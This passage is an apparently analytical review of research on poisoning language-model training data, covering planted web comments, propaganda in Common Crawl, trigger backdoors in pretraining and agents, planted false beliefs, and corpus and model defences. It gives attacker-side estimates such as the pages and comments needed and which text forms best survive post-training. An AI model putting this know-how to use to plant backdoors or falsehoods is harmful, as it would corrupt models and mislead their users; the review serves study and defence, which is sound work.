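The best-documented large-scale attempt at something similar is the Pravda network of Russian propaganda sites. *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026), from the Atlantic Council's Digital Forensic Research Lab, found that Common Crawl's archive held 37 pages from the network's English-language site in November 2024 and roughly 40,000 a year later. The lab attributes the rise partly to the site's sitemap, a list of its pages that makes them easy for crawlers to find.

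40,000 pages is about 0.002% of what Common Crawl captures in one month. DFRLab still expects the material to skew future answers on subjects that matter to Russian foreign policy. That is possible, particularly where little else has been written, but the count covers only pages in the archive, and developers discard most of what they take from it. The lab's test couldn't settle the question either, because it used Llama 3.1 405B, whose training data end in December 2023, before most of the network's articles existed.

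To test older propaganda, the researchers gave the model the opening of an article and checked whether it continued with the original text. It reproduced most of a January 2023 article by the Russian state broadcaster RT about supposed US biological laboratories in Ukraine, which Common Crawl had archived at least 17 times that year. It could not reproduce articles from Reliable Russian News, a site run by another Russian operation, although the archive held nearly 10,000 of that site's pages. DFRLab concludes that an archived page isn't necessarily used for training. That is surely right, but this test can't establish it, because a model can train on a page without memorising it word for word.

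### The odds for a planted comment

Researchers can more easily study what happens between the web page and the corpus when the pipeline is fully public. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) use such a pipeline to study comment sections. Their attacker uses automated accounts to post under articles on other people's websites, as comment spammers have long done. The attacker has no access to the training data or the model, and doesn't know which pages a crawler will collect. The attacker may want to make a future model repeat certain claims, or simply to make the model worse.

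Their method, called HALFLIFE, splits the inclusion probability into three factors:

$$P(\text{include}) = P(\text{injectable}) \times P(\text{captured} \mid \text{injectable}) \times P(\text{not filtered} \mid \text{captured}).$$

A page is injectable if an outsider can place text on it. The text is captured if it remains after a program extracts the running text from the page's code. The factors are averages over pages and hold for one kind of planted text and one data pipeline.

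To estimate the first factor, Graf and colleagues searched 181,857 pages from a December 2025 Common Crawl archive for the code of known comment systems and found it on 3.4% of them. This is probably an overestimate, since not every comment section is open to everyone. In a separate count of 372,883 pages with comments, only 84,429 accepted posts from people without an account.

The researchers simulated the attack by replacing existing comments in stored copies of pages with their own text, because posting on real websites could have harmed the sites or their readers. The planted comments were short questions with answers, averaging 37.5 words, and favoured one company over a competitor, such as Boeing over Airbus. The researchers then ran the same extraction program that the makers of Dolma 3 had used, and 71.9% of the planted comments came through. As a check, they also posted test comments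 on private copies of WordPress, by far the most common platform in their sample. These comments appeared in both the page's code and the extracted text.

The third factor is the share of pages that pass the filters, which again come from Dolma 3. Simple rules on features such as length, repetition and blocked addresses let through 28.8% of the pages. A check for English kept 40.4% of those, and a quality score kept 47.1% of what was left, so 5.5% of the pages passed all three steps. The first two steps alone let through 11.6%, not far from the roughly 15% of Common Crawl documents that survived similar rules when the Olmo 3 team built the corpus.

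That similarity suggests that the filters judge whole documents. A 37-word comment is a small part of most pages, so whether it survives depends largely on the rest of the page. The other results fit this reading. Pages with their natural comments survived at a rate of 7.2%, a difference Graf and colleagues do not consider significant. In another experiment, they had a language model reword the planted text over several rounds, and survival did not significantly improve.

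Multiplying the factors gives

$$0.034 \times 0.719 \times 0.055 \approx 0.0013,$$

or about 0.13%. The paper's introduction says 0.15%, but the measurements in the body of the paper support the lower number.

### How many pages an attacker would need

If each attempt succeeds with probability $p$, an attacker who wants $n$ poisoned documents in the corpus has to try about $n/p$ pages. Graf and colleagues use $n = 250$, the number that was enough to plant a backdoor in experiments by Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute. With $p = 0.0013$, the attacker would have to try about 190,000 pages. Most of these attempts would fail immediately because the page has nowhere to post.

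| Stage | Share that passes | Pages left (rounded) |
|---|---|---|
| Pages attempted | | 190,000 |
| Page has a comment section | 3.4% | 6,500 |
| Comment survives text extraction | 71.9% | 4,600 |
| Page passes simple rules | 28.8% | 1,300 |
| Page passes the English check | 40.4% | 540 |
| Page passes the quality score | 47.1% | 250 |

So the attacker would have to post about 6,500 comments, which is well within reach of automated spam.

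However, the example combines results for two kinds of text. The 250 documents taught models to produce gibberish after a trigger, whereas the 0.13% applies to fluent sentences about car makers, aircraft and vaccines. A comment full of random characters might be less likely to pass the filters, and someone who wants a model to prefer Boeing can't assume that 250 documents are enough. When Graf and colleagues trained small models on such comments, they set the amount as a share of all training text, and the effect shrank considerably after post-training.

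They also point out that 0.13% of Common Crawl contains more documents than Wikipedia contributes to Dolma 3. The comparison holds only for an attacker who tries every page in the crawl, and a single monthly crawl has about two billion pages. The attacker in the table ends up with 250 documents.

### What the estimate leaves out

HALFLIFE has no factor for moderation. The researchers replaced comments that were already in the archive, so those comments had passed any spam filter and no moderator had removed them before the crawler came. A new comment from an automated account would often be blocked or removed. If nine out of ten disappeared before the crawler's visit, the attacker would need 1.9 million pages instead of 190,000. Graf and colleagues acknowledge that some sites may have protections against bots that don't show in the page's code. Thousands of similar comments about the same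 two companies could also attract attention, and a developer who learned of the campaign could search the corpus for them.

The calculation also leaves out factors that would help the attacker. It accounts for only one crawl, but developers combine many. The Common Crawl documents behind Olmo 3 would fill over a hundred monthly crawls, so a comment that stays online for years may have several chances to be included. The attacker could also choose pages instead of taking them at random. According to the paper, this should help, especially against models whose developers publish their data and tools, but it doesn't measure by how much.

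The largest uncertainty is whether the estimate applies to commercial models, because all the filter figures come from Dolma 3. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic don't disclose their filters, and their crawlers may not collect the same pages as Common Crawl. A stricter quality filter, or one that strips comments first, could reduce the 0.13% to almost nothing, while a looser one could raise it. The estimate makes comment poisoning plausible for models trained on open data, but it is little help in judging how likely it is for ChatGPT or Claude.

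### Why advertisements failed

Graf and colleagues applied the same analysis to programmatic advertising, in which an automated auction decides what fills a slot on a page. This seems a better route than comments because anyone can pay for space on thousands of sites, and the sites' owners don't approve each advertisement.

Researchers examined over a million advertising slots on 330,567 archived pages and found no text advertisements. Almost 93% of the slots were empty. The auction to fill a slot takes place in the reader's browser, which has to run JavaScript to start it. Common Crawl saves the page as the server sends it and doesn't run scripts, so the archive contains only the empty slot.

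Some crawlers do run scripts, so the researchers loaded 10,000 of the pages again in an automated browser. Most of the advertising slots now filled, but 75.9% of them held frames from another website, which browsers keep separate from the surrounding page, so the advertisement appeared on the screen but not in the page's text. A further 5.6% contained text, but no advertiser had written it. About two thirds of that was lists of suggested topics that Google displays when it has no advertisement to show, and the rest was stray code. The study did not cover sponsored articles or banners that a site sells directly.

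Loading articles with JavaScript has also kept a good deal of Chinese propaganda out of Common Crawl. Glassbridge is Google's name for a group of Chinese public relations firms that run networks of supposed news sites. Many of these sites load their articles this way, and DFRLab found no article text in the several archived pages it checked. Press releases on the same network don't depend on scripts, and Common Crawl archived them normally. One, from the state broadcaster CGTN, advertised a documentary about the Iraq War, and Llama 3.1 could continue it almost word for word.

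## What poisoned training data does to a model

A planted comment that gets past the filters adds a few dozen tokens to a corpus of billions. Whether it changes the model depends on how many similar comments got through and on what the attacker wants the model to learn. Researchers have mostly tested backdoors, which show only when a prompt contains the trigger, and false beliefs, which can affect any answer on their subject. The best-known result is that 250 documents are enough to plant a backdoor, but writers often quote results for one aim as if they held for the other.

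### How many documents a backdoor needs

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, asked whether an attack's success depends on the share of the training data that is poisoned or on the number of poisoned documents. Earlier experiments had poisoned a fixed share, such as 0.1%. If success depends on the share, larger models are safer, because developers train them on more text and an attacker has to plant more documents to reach the same share.

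The team pretrained models from scratch with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion weights. They trained each size on about 20 tokens per weight, a common rule of thumb for making the best use of a given amount of computing. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and on double that amount, giving eight set-ups in all. For each set-up, they mixed 100, 250 or 500 planted documents into the training data at random positions. They ran every combination with three random seeds, producing 72 models.

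Each planted document opened with ordinary text, followed by the trigger and several hundred tokens of gibberish. To test whether the models had learned the backdoor, the researchers had them continue 300 texts with and without the trigger and compared the perplexity of the continuations. Perplexity measures how unpredictable a text is. A value of 50 means that each token was, on average, as hard to guess as a pick from 50 equally likely ones. The researchers counted the attack as a success if the trigger raised perplexity by more than 50, because the text was then noticeably worse.

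Planting 250 documents raised perplexity by more than 200 at every model size, but the attack failed with 100. The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, which is 0.0035% of the smallest model's training data and 0.00016% of the largest model's. The backdoor worked just as well in the largest model, even though the planted share of its data was more than 20 times smaller. The models also learned the backdoor at about the same point in training, after seeing roughly the same number of planted documents.

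The runs with half and double the data are important because larger models learn more from each example. If model size and data had always grown together, this faster learning could have hidden the effect of diluting the poison. But these runs cover only 10 to 40 tokens per weight. Olmo 3's training mix has about 6 trillion tokens, or well over 100 per weight for its 32-billion-weight model. Souly and colleagues tested no model with a ratio that high.

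The researchers tried a second backdoor on Pythia, a public model with 6.9 billion weights, by resuming its pretraining from a partly trained copy. The trigger made the model switch from English to German. The planted share ranged from 0.1% to 5%, and again the number of planted examples the model had trained on predicted success, whatever the share. When many planted examples fell into the same batch, the group of texts used to compute one adjustment of the weights, the backdoor took more of them to work. The researchers suspect that learning the behaviour takes a certain number of separate adjustments.

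Once the language-switching backdoor worked almost every time, the researchers continued training the model on clean text for at least 1,700 more steps. The backdoor slowly weakened, and how quickly depended on how they had mixed in the planted examples. They compared only three mixtures and drew no general rule from them.

In fine-tuning, too, the number of poisoned examples mattered more than their share of the data. Souly and colleagues taught Llama 3.1 8B to comply with harmful requests when a trigger was present, and raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference. *PoisonForge* (Sun, Suri and colleagues, 2026) reports a related effect without a trigger. Ten planted examples alongside 1,000 clean ones made models work a chosen name, place, animal or year into the poems they wrote. In the settings that suited the attack best, 11 of 12 models did this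 in more than 70% of poems, although the average over all settings was 38.8%. The result isn't evidence about rare triggers or beliefs, because the type of task acts as the trigger and the poems assert nothing false. Both attacks also require the attacker to get examples into the fine-tuning data.

### Whether the poison rate matters after all

Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-Training Data Poisoning*, might seem to contradict the constant number, since the harm they study depends on the share of poison. They trained models on partly corrupted text and compared each with a matched clean model on ordinary text. The relative increase in perplexity, $\Delta$, roughly followed a power law in the poison rate $\varepsilon$:

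$$\Delta \approx C\,\varepsilon^{a}.$$

The exponent $a$ was not a whole number and varied with model size and training length. A simple, smooth account of learning predicts $a = 2$, meaning that doubling the poison quadruples the damage. Most of the paper is a mathematical explanation of how other values can arise.

The explanation uses a much simpler learner, a linear regression that estimates many separate quantities. If the learner has only a handful of clean examples for each quantity, a single poisoned example can pull an estimate far off, and lowering the poison rate $\varepsilon$ makes such errors rarer but not smaller. With plenty of clean examples for each quantity, the poison is diluted in every estimate. In one worked setting, the damage is proportional to $\sqrt{\varepsilon}$ when clean data are scarce and to $\varepsilon$ when they are ample. Cutting the poison rate to a hundredth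 therefore cuts the damage to a tenth when clean data are scarce and to a hundredth when they are ample.

Halder and colleagues studied a different kind of harm, so their result does not qualify the constant-number claim. They measured general quality on clean text, used larger shares of poison than the backdoor studies, and said they did not measure whether a backdoor worked. A backdoor is meant to leave general quality intact, and the models of Souly and colleagues still wrote coherent text when the trigger was absent. A model could therefore lose almost no general quality if 0.00016% of its training data were poisoned and still have a working backdoor. The evidence for the figure of 250 poisoned documents is limited by the simple behaviours tested, the moderate model sizes and the lack of post-training.

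### Which backdoors survive post-training

Souly and colleagues tested the pretrained models without turning them into assistants. They write that they have not shown an attack that lasts through realistic post-training. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) nevertheless cites the study as showing that poison in pretraining survives instruction tuning (training on example answers) and preference training (training on pairs of better and worse answers).

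The evidence that poisoning survives later training comes from an earlier experiment, *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* (Zhang, Rando and colleagues, 2024). The researchers pretrained models of about 600 million to 7 billion weights on 100 billion tokens, 0.1% of which (100 million) were planted. They wrote the planted text as chats between a user and an assistant, without knowing the format post-training would use. They then put the models through clean instruction tuning and preference training.

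Researchers planted three backdoors, each in separate models. The first makes a model produce gibberish. It survived almost intact, triggering gibberish in response to as many as 100% of prompts containing the trigger. The second makes a model repeat its context, which may include confidential instructions. It also survived, and in models with more than a billion weights it leaked more than a handwritten extraction prompt got from clean models. The third was meant to make a model comply with harmful requests, but it did not measurably survive. Its trigger still disturbed the models and often made their answers incoherent, but they were no less safe than clean models.

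Zhang and colleagues then lowered the poison rate, but only for the gibberish backdoor. The backdoor had a clear effect at rates of 0.001% (a million tokens in their corpus) and above, and they do not claim an effect at 0.0001% (100,000 tokens). This agrees reasonably well with Souly and colleagues, whose attack failed with 100 documents (about 168,000 tokens) and worked with 250, although the two studies used documents of different lengths and measured at different stages. The abstract of the Zhang paper gives the 0.001% figure after listing four attacks, including one on beliefs, so readers could easily mistake it for a result about beliefs.

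Hu and colleagues studied agents that run commands on a computer. They pretrained models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion weights on 100 billion tokens, 0.1% of which were planted text, then trained each into an agent on clean data, with reinforcement learning as the last stage. The planted text was meant to make the agent take a harmful action when it saw a trigger. This backdoor lasted through every stage of training and was stronger in larger models. With the more effective of two triggers, the largest model took the action at least once in 32 attempts on 92.7% of test prompts, compared with 13.1% for the smallest.

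The attack was much weaker at lower poison rates. With the less effective trigger, the share of prompts that led to the action fell from 20.0% to 1.4% when the researchers cut the planted text from 0.1% to 0.0005% of the corpus. The lower rate still meant 2,500 documents, ten times the number in the gibberish experiment. This was a single run, but it suggests that a simple backdoor needs 250 documents to work before post-training, and that a more complicated one that has to survive post-training may need far more.

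The form of the planted text also made a large difference. Some documents demonstrated the behaviour in a chat, while others stated as fact, in ordinary prose, that the trigger calls for the action. With the better trigger, the largest model took the action on 92.7% of prompts after training on the statements and on 3.2% after training on the demonstrations. Hu and colleagues suggest that clean chat training overwrites a demonstrated pattern but does not contradict a stated rule. If they are right, the most durable way to install this backdoor was to teach the model a false belief about the trigger.

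### How far planted text shifts a belief

A belief attack has no trigger, and its success is harder to measure than that of an attack that makes a model produce gibberish. Zhang and colleagues chose 50 pairs of products and 50 pairs of things that differ in some factual respect, such as the areas of Texas and California. At a poison rate of 0.1%, they planted chats that always favoured one side of each pair, which was the wrong side for the factual pairs. After post-training the models, they asked new questions about the same pairs and checked which of two answers each model gave a higher probability. The poisoned models favoured the planted side more often than clean models did, for both products and facts. A poisoned model with 7 billion weights also wrote that Texas is slightly smaller than California and gave false areas for both states.

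A 2025 study of medical models by Alber and colleagues in *Nature Medicine* examined the text that models generate. According to *Misinformation Without Triggers* (Tian and Rizoiu, 2026), the study compared poisoned models with matched clean ones and used blinded clinical review to judge whether the generated passages were harmful. Reviewing generated text gets closer to what a patient would experience than comparing two probabilities does.

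The best evidence on how the amount of planted text affects a model comes from Graf and colleagues, who first traced comments through the filters and then trained models on them. They pretrained models of 65 million to 1.3 billion weights on about 40 tokens per weight. For each of three pairs of companies (Citroën and Renault, Boeing and Airbus, Pfizer and Moderna), they planted 40 short texts favouring the first company, repeated until they made up 0.001%, 0.01% or 0.1% of the training tokens. They then tuned the models on clean instructions. Using 20 other texts per pair, they tested how often a model gave a higher probability to the version favouring the first company than to the same text with the names swapped.

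Clean models preferred the planted company 51% to 57% of the time. The table shows how many percentage points above that level the models rose when the planted texts were written as chats.

| Model size | Training tokens, approx. | 0.001%, before tuning | 0.1%, before tuning | 0.001%, after tuning | 0.1%, after tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 65M | 2.6 billion | +3.0 | +18.6 | +1.8 | +7.4 |
| 150M | 6 billion | +4.7 | +20.1 | +3.1 | +5.6 |
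| 260M | 10 billion | +6.5 | +19.6 | +4.2 | +4.9 |
| 709M | 28 billion | +11.1 | +20.7 | +1.5 | +0.9 |
| 1.3B | 52 billion | +11.2 | +19.0 | +2.3 | +2.6 |

Before instruction tuning, training data with 0.1% planted text had about the same effect on models of every size. Tuning then removed most of the effect, especially in the larger models. The smallest model kept about 40% of it, the 709M model 4% and the 1.3B model 14%. In the largest model, a hundred times as much planted text made little difference after tuning (2.6 points instead of 2.3). With only 60 test texts, shifts of that size could well be noise.

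The form of the text also mattered. At 0.1%, planted texts without chat or question-and-answer labels moved the untuned 1.3B model by 18.2 points, nearly as much as the chats did, but the effect disappeared after tuning (−0.3 points). Propaganda on a real website is more likely to resemble these unlabeled texts than a transcript of a chat with an assistant.

These experiments measure a preference between two names. A model that rates "Boeing is better" as slightly more probable than "Airbus is better" may still give a balanced answer when a user asks which is better, so the scores don't show how often users would read the planted claim.

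### The same amount of text, used for a backdoor and for a belief

The backdoor and belief results are easier to compare in tokens. The 1.3B model trained on about 52 billion tokens, so 0.001% of its training data is about 520,000 tokens, slightly more than the 420,000 in 250 backdoor documents.

| Planted text | Tokens | Result before post-training | Result after post-training |
|---|---|---|---|
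| 250 backdoor documents, Souly and colleagues | 420,000 | Gibberish after the trigger, in models up to 13B | Not tested |
| 0.001% belief text, Graf and colleagues, 1.3B model | 520,000 | Preference rises from 52.5% to 63.7% | From 51.3% to 53.6% |
| 0.1% belief text, same model | 52 million | Preference rises from 52.5% to 71.5% | From 51.3% to 54.0% |

An attacker can use roughly half a million poisoned tokens to install a reliable backdoor in a pretrained model or to shift a preference by 11 points. A hundred times as much text shifts the preference by 19 points.

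The number of separate texts differs even more. At about 50 tokens per planted comment, 520,000 tokens is about 10,000 comments and 52 million is about a million. If each page has a 0.13% chance of inclusion, the attacker would have to try about 8 million pages for the smaller amount and 800 million for the larger, compared with 190,000 for the 250 backdoor documents.

Graf and colleagues found that having a model rewrite web text before training removed the signal from gibberish but kept about two thirds of the belief claims. A claim can survive rewording, whereas a backdoor of this sort depends on its exact trigger.

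### What a learned falsehood does to later decisions

A model may give the planted answer to a direct question without using it for anything else. Tian and Rizoiu tested this by continuing the training of existing models on false statements such as "The capital of France is Berlin", with 1,000 statements for each country. They trained matched models the same way on the true capitals. This training is far more concentrated than anything a web page could deliver in pretraining, so the experiment shows what happens after a model has learned a falsehood, not how easily it learns one.

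On direct tests, the eight models rated the false capital as more probable in 95.8% to 100% of cases. The researchers then used the models in a game where a simple program had to pick a country's capital from eight city cards, using only a model's answers to seven yes-or-no questions, such as whether the capital of France is one of four named cities. The program picked the false capital only 1.7 to 14.4 percentage points more often than with the matched models. Total accuracy fell by 3.3 to 26.4 points, partly because a mixture of true and false answers can lead the program to a third city.

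A model that answered a direct question correctly could still make the wrong decision. After a smaller dose of 500 statements, the smallest model still preferred the true capital in 15 of 33 cases when asked directly. Those 15 cases accounted for 26 of the 63 games in which the choice changed from the true capital to the false one.

Tian and Rizoiu also tried to undo the damage. More training on text that did not mention the affected countries didn't help, and the model began with the false capital on 146 of 165 prompts, up from 121. After training on the true statements, the models preferred the true capital 96.4% to 100% of the time when asked directly. But in one experiment they scored 10.8% in the game, slightly worse than picking a card at random. Models that had never learned the false capitals scored 88.4% after the same training.

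The corrected models' yes-or-no answers were nearly random when false statements had replaced the true ones in the training text. The models had not gone back to the false capitals, which came up in only 25 of 825 games. Accuracy after correction was 82.7% when the false statements appeared alongside the true ones. That case is more like the web, where a planted page rarely removes the correct ones. Both results come from a single model with three runs each.

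The researchers also used real misinformation, Facebook posts about the 2019–20 Australian bushfires which claimed that police had arrested more than 180 people for arson in New South Wales. In fact, 183 people faced legal action of some kind, and police charged 24 with deliberately lighting fires. After training on the posts, a model's answers about the fires included the claim that people had been arrested for arson in 15 of 36 cases, compared with 1 of 36 after training on neutral text and 3 of 36 after training on corrected posts. Most of the questions didn't mention arson.

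Only seven of those 15 answers contained the number 183. Others gave 133, 18 or 13 arrests, so searching for 183 would have missed more than half of the false accounts. The researchers also varied the number and the wording separately. The model learned the false story from passages that referred to arrests for arson, even when they gave the correct number, 24, but never from passages that referred to charges.

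### Why a belief may need more text

A likely reason for the difference is that a rare trigger appears nowhere else in the corpus, while a belief has to compete with everything else on its subject. Suppose that a certain opening appears $n_p$ times with the planted continuation and $n_t$ times with a true one. The pretraining loss over these passages is smallest when the model gives the planted continuation the probability

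$$\frac{n_p}{n_p + n_t}.$$

For a rare trigger, $n_t = 0$ and the fraction is 1, however large the rest of the corpus is. If a corpus contains 250 planted statements of a false claim and 10,000 true statements that contradict it, the fraction is about 2.4%. A corpus twice the size would probably contain twice as many true statements. The formula is idealised, because a model seldom sees the same opening twice and mostly generalises from similar ones.

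By this reasoning, a false belief is easier to plant when little existing text contradicts it. Nobody has written that water from the invented Lindmoor spring is useless against kidney stones, so the claim that it helps would compete with almost as little contradicting text as a trigger does, while a false claim about a common vaccine would compete with a great deal. The pretraining experiments used familiar companies, products and places, so they did not test obscure or invented subjects.

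Several results fit this explanation. The number of documents needed for a backdoor hardly changed as the amount of clean data grew. The backdoor for harmful requests, which did not survive, was also the one that faced competition, because safety training teaches models to refuse the same sort of request. Zhang and colleagues suggest another possible reason, that their models were too weak to learn such a complex behaviour. The false capitals persisted through training on unrelated text and disappeared only after training on statements of the true ones. In the regression model of Halder and colleagues, poison likewise does more harm where clean examples are few, but they do not apply the model to beliefs.

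The results of Graf and colleagues fit less well with the idea that planted text has to outweigh other text, which implies that the same amount should do less in a larger corpus. Before tuning, about 2.6 million planted tokens moved the 65M model by 18.6 points, and about 2.8 million moved the 709M model by 17.6, even though the larger model had trained on 11 times as much text. In another comparison, about 600,000 tokens moved the 150M model by 16.0 points and 520,000 moved the 1.3B model by 11.2, which suggests some dilution. Before tuning, the amount of planted text therefore seems to explain the effect on beliefs at least as well as its share of the corpus does. Perhaps the web contains few direct comparisons of Boeing and Airbus, so even these claims had little competition.

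Competing facts don't easily explain why instruction tuning removed the preferences, either. The tuning data consisted of general chat and safety examples, and presumably few of them compared Citroën with Renault. Tuning changes how a model answers questions in general, which may be enough to remove a weak preference. A backdoor is more likely to remain because no tuning example contains its trigger.

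Model size and the form of the text also had opposite effects in two of the studies. Graf and colleagues found that larger models kept less of the planted preference and that plain prose left the weakest trace of it, while Hu and colleagues found that their backdoors lasted better in larger models and when plain prose stated the rule. One possible reason is that Hu and colleagues used more varied text. They wrote documents on thousands of topics and in dozens of styles, whereas Graf and colleagues repeated 40 short texts, each about 260 times at the lowest rate in the largest model. A model may learn a general rule from varied documents but only how to complete certain sentences from repeated ones.

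Neither Zhang and colleagues nor Graf and colleagues tested the explanation directly by varying the amount of true text on a subject while holding the planted text fixed. In a corpus of 6 trillion tokens, an attacker who wanted the effect that Graf and colleagues measured at a share of 0.001% in their largest model would need about 520,000 planted tokens if the effect depends on the amount of planted text, and 60 million if it depends on the share.

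## Defending the training corpus

Even 60 million planted tokens would be only one in every 100,000 in a 6-trillion-token corpus, so a developer can't realistically find them by reading. *Evolving Safety Landscape of Multi-Modal Large Language Models* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) sorts the automatic defences by when a developer applies them. Before training, the developer can remove suspicious text. During training, it can limit how far suspicious examples move the weights, and afterwards it can test the model and try to repair it. Some of the tests need only the model's answers, so outsiders can run them too.

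### Checks on the source

The hashes that Carlini and colleagues recommended for image datasets show whether a file has changed since the dataset's makers recorded it, but not whether its content was sound at that time. If a crawler saved the Lindmoor post today, its hash would still match in ten years. Hash checks therefore can't stop someone who publishes a falsehood before the crawler arrives, though they do stop someone who buys an expired domain or tampers with stored files.

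The benefit of holding back a Wikipedia snapshot depends on the length of the delay. About a third of reversions came more than an hour after the edit, so a one-hour delay would miss a similar share of the bad edits made just before copying and later undone. Copying the articles in random order makes it harder to time an edit but doesn't remove any bad edits. Neither measure helps with the many websites that have no volunteer editors. In 2023 Carlini and colleagues knew of no real poisoning attack on a web-scale dataset, so there was no record of how these defences performed against actual attackers.

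A blocklist excludes pages from listed addresses. It can keep out a propaganda site, provided that someone has identified the site and all its sister sites. The rules behind Dolma 3 include a blocklist, but Graf and colleagues measured its effect only together with the other simple rules. An attacker can avoid a blocklist by commenting on other people's websites, because blocking those sites would also remove ordinary newspapers and blogs.

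Graf and colleagues suggest three defences against planted comments but tested none of them. A developer could remove comments before extracting the text, or filter them separately from the article. This would keep out most planted comments but would also lose genuine discussions. The developer could also give less weight to pages where anyone can post without an account, which were about 23% of the pages with comments in their count. An attacker would then have to register on the other sites, which is slower but still possible. Finally, the developer could compare copies of a page from successive crawls and flag those with new comments, though this would also flag every active discussion.

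### Filters and rewriting

In the HALFLIFE experiments, deduplication did not change how many planted comments survived, because the filter compared whole documents and two different articles with the same comment are still different documents. A filter that compared paragraphs would catch exact copies, but an attacker can have a language model word each comment differently.

A more basic limitation of quality classifiers is that they can pass false statements. Developers usually train them to recognise text that resembles Wikipedia or teaching material, and a false statement can resemble both. One test comment claimed that gravity does not exist in Australia, and it passed the quality filter with a score about 300 times the minimum for its topic.

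Some developers have a language model rewrite web pages in cleaner prose before training on them. To test how this affects poisoned text, Graf and colleagues took documents that had passed every filter, planted four kinds of text in them and split them into passages of up to 225 words. They then had GPT-4o-mini paraphrase each passage in the style of Wikipedia.

| Planted text | Documents | What the researchers looked for afterwards | Share that kept it |
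|---|---|---|---|
| Gibberish after a trigger | 257 | Trigger and gibberish | 1.2% |
| Question repeated after a trigger | 310 | The word-for-word repetition | 1.0% |
| Harmful answer after a trigger | 300 | The trigger | 6.7% |
| Harmful answer after a trigger | 300 | The harmful content | 70.0% |
| Claim that one company is better than another | 300 | The claim | 65.3% |

Paraphrasing changes a text's wording but keeps its meaning. It can therefore remove gibberish, which has no meaning to keep, and random triggers, which look like typing errors. But a false claim is part of the text's meaning, so a model that paraphrases well will preserve it. To remove the claim, the model would have to recognise it as false and be allowed to drop it. It could do this for a claim about gravity in Australia, but it has nothing to compare the Lindmoor post with. A developer could tell the model to omit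 whatever it can't confirm, but it would then also omit recent news and new research, which are among the main reasons for crawling the web again.

Rewriting may still weaken the claims that survive. Only 34.3% of the documents kept the claim in the form of a question and answer, and in the training experiments, planted texts without question-and-answer labels had no effect on the largest model after instruction tuning, though the differences there were small enough to be noise. Rewriting may also be less effective against triggers than the table suggests. Hu and colleagues got their most durable backdoor from prose that stated a rule about the trigger, a kind of text that Graf and colleagues did not test. The trigger is the subject of the sentence in such prose, so a paraphrasing model may be more likely to keep it than when it is stuck onto an unrelated question.

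### Training over the poison

If poison gets through, more training on clean text may weaken its effect. In one experiment, Souly and colleagues gave Pythia five batches of planted text near the end of its pretraining and then finished the run on clean data. The attack's success fell roughly with the logarithm of the number of clean steps, so each further drop took much longer than the one before. Right after the poisoning, phrases that resembled the trigger sometimes set off the backdoor too. Clean training quickly stopped this, which made the backdoor harder to find by accident even as it became a little weaker.

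Clean fine-tuning weakened a backdoor more when the team had planted it at the start of fine-tuning. After 100,000 clean examples, the attack on Llama 3.1 8B almost never worked, however many poisoned examples the model had seen.

Training against the specific behaviour needs far fewer examples. Souly and colleagues taught GPT-3.5 Turbo to answer in German after a trigger, then fine-tuned it on German questions with English answers. With 100 such examples, the attack's success rate fell below 30%. In Pythia, where the backdoor came from pretraining, 2,000 examples brought it almost to zero. Developers can use this method without knowing the trigger, but they must know what the backdoor makes the model do. They already train their models to refuse harmful requests, which gives some protection against backdoors that unlock such requests, but they have no reason to train against a behaviour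 that nobody has thought of.

Training a model on true statements can only partly repair a false belief, as the game with capital cities showed, and it can damage other knowledge. Tian and Rizoiu trained a model with 9 billion weights on statements about capitals, then gave it a general test of 14,042 questions. Its score fell by 4.4 percentage points when the statements were false and by 4.1 when they were true, so most of the loss came from training on one narrow subject. Mixing in other training material might reduce the loss.

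### Looking for a backdoor

A developer that suspects a backdoor can search the finished model for one. According to *ToxScreen* (2026), success depends on what the searcher has to work with, and earlier studies often assumed knowledge no real defender would have. The paper tests four search methods and provides a collection of deliberately poisoned models. Some of these models scored very differently from normal on truthfulness tests, and many became easier to prompt into breaking their rules. Such side effects could alert a developer who doesn't know the trigger, but they aren't dependable. The poisoned Pythia model of Souly and colleagues scored within about one percentage point of the clean version on seven standard tests.

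IARPA, the US intelligence community's research agency, has funded scanners meant to detect poisoned models. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026) describes trials that included three closed OpenAI models. Researchers had poisoned these models through OpenAI's fine-tuning service by putting triggers into 20 of 200 examples. The trials tested whether a scanner could tell poisoned models from clean ones and how closely it could reconstruct the text that the trigger was meant to produce.

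These conditions favour the scanner. About half the models in the trials were poisoned, whereas in practice the share is presumably tiny. Suppose one model in 1,000 has a backdoor, and a scanner finds every backdoor but raises a false alarm on 5% of clean models. It would flag about 50 clean models for each poisoned one. A poison rate of 10% is also more than 60,000 times the rate at which 250 documents were enough to compromise a model with 13 billion weights.

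Defenders can also look inside the model. *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits* (Lasnier, Antoun and colleagues, 2026) studied models of 1, 8 and 24 billion weights with a backdoor from pretraining that switched the output language. It identified the ten attention heads (parts of a model that carry information from one position in the text to another) that mattered most for the trigger and the ten that mattered most for choosing a language normally. The two lists shared roughly three to six heads, depending on the model. The backdoor worked through components the model already used to choose a language. A defender therefore knows roughly where to look, but removing those components could damage the model's normal command of languages.

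A false belief has no trigger for a backdoor detector to find. In *Detect, Unlearn, Restore*, Thota and Nilizadeh (2026) poisoned document-summarising models so that they misbehaved on ordinary input, and standard backdoor detectors caught fewer than 4% of them. The researchers instead made small, meaning-preserving changes to a document's opening sentences and measured how much more often the summary left those sentences out. Poisoned models were two to three times as sensitive to the changes as clean ones, and the test separated the two groups without error. It works because summarising models rely heavily on the start of a document, and poisoning increases that reliance. There is no obvious equivalent test for a chatbot that has learned something false about mineral water.

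General tests don't reveal such a belief either. Tian and Rizoiu's models trained on truths and those trained on falsehoods scored 0.3 points apart, well within the margin of error. Finding the false capitals required asking about capitals, and even then a test that only compared probabilities could miss them. In three model families, some written answers gave the false capital even though the model assigned the true one a higher probability.

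### Tracing and unlearning

Once a false answer turns up, the developer will want to know which documents caused it. The simplest method is to search the corpus for the wording of the answer. This fails when the model has reworded the claim or changed its details, as the models trained on the bushfire posts did with the number of arrests. A search would find nothing in a case Souly and colleagues cite from Bouaziz and others, in which a model learned a response to a particular prompt although neither the prompt nor the response appeared in its training data.

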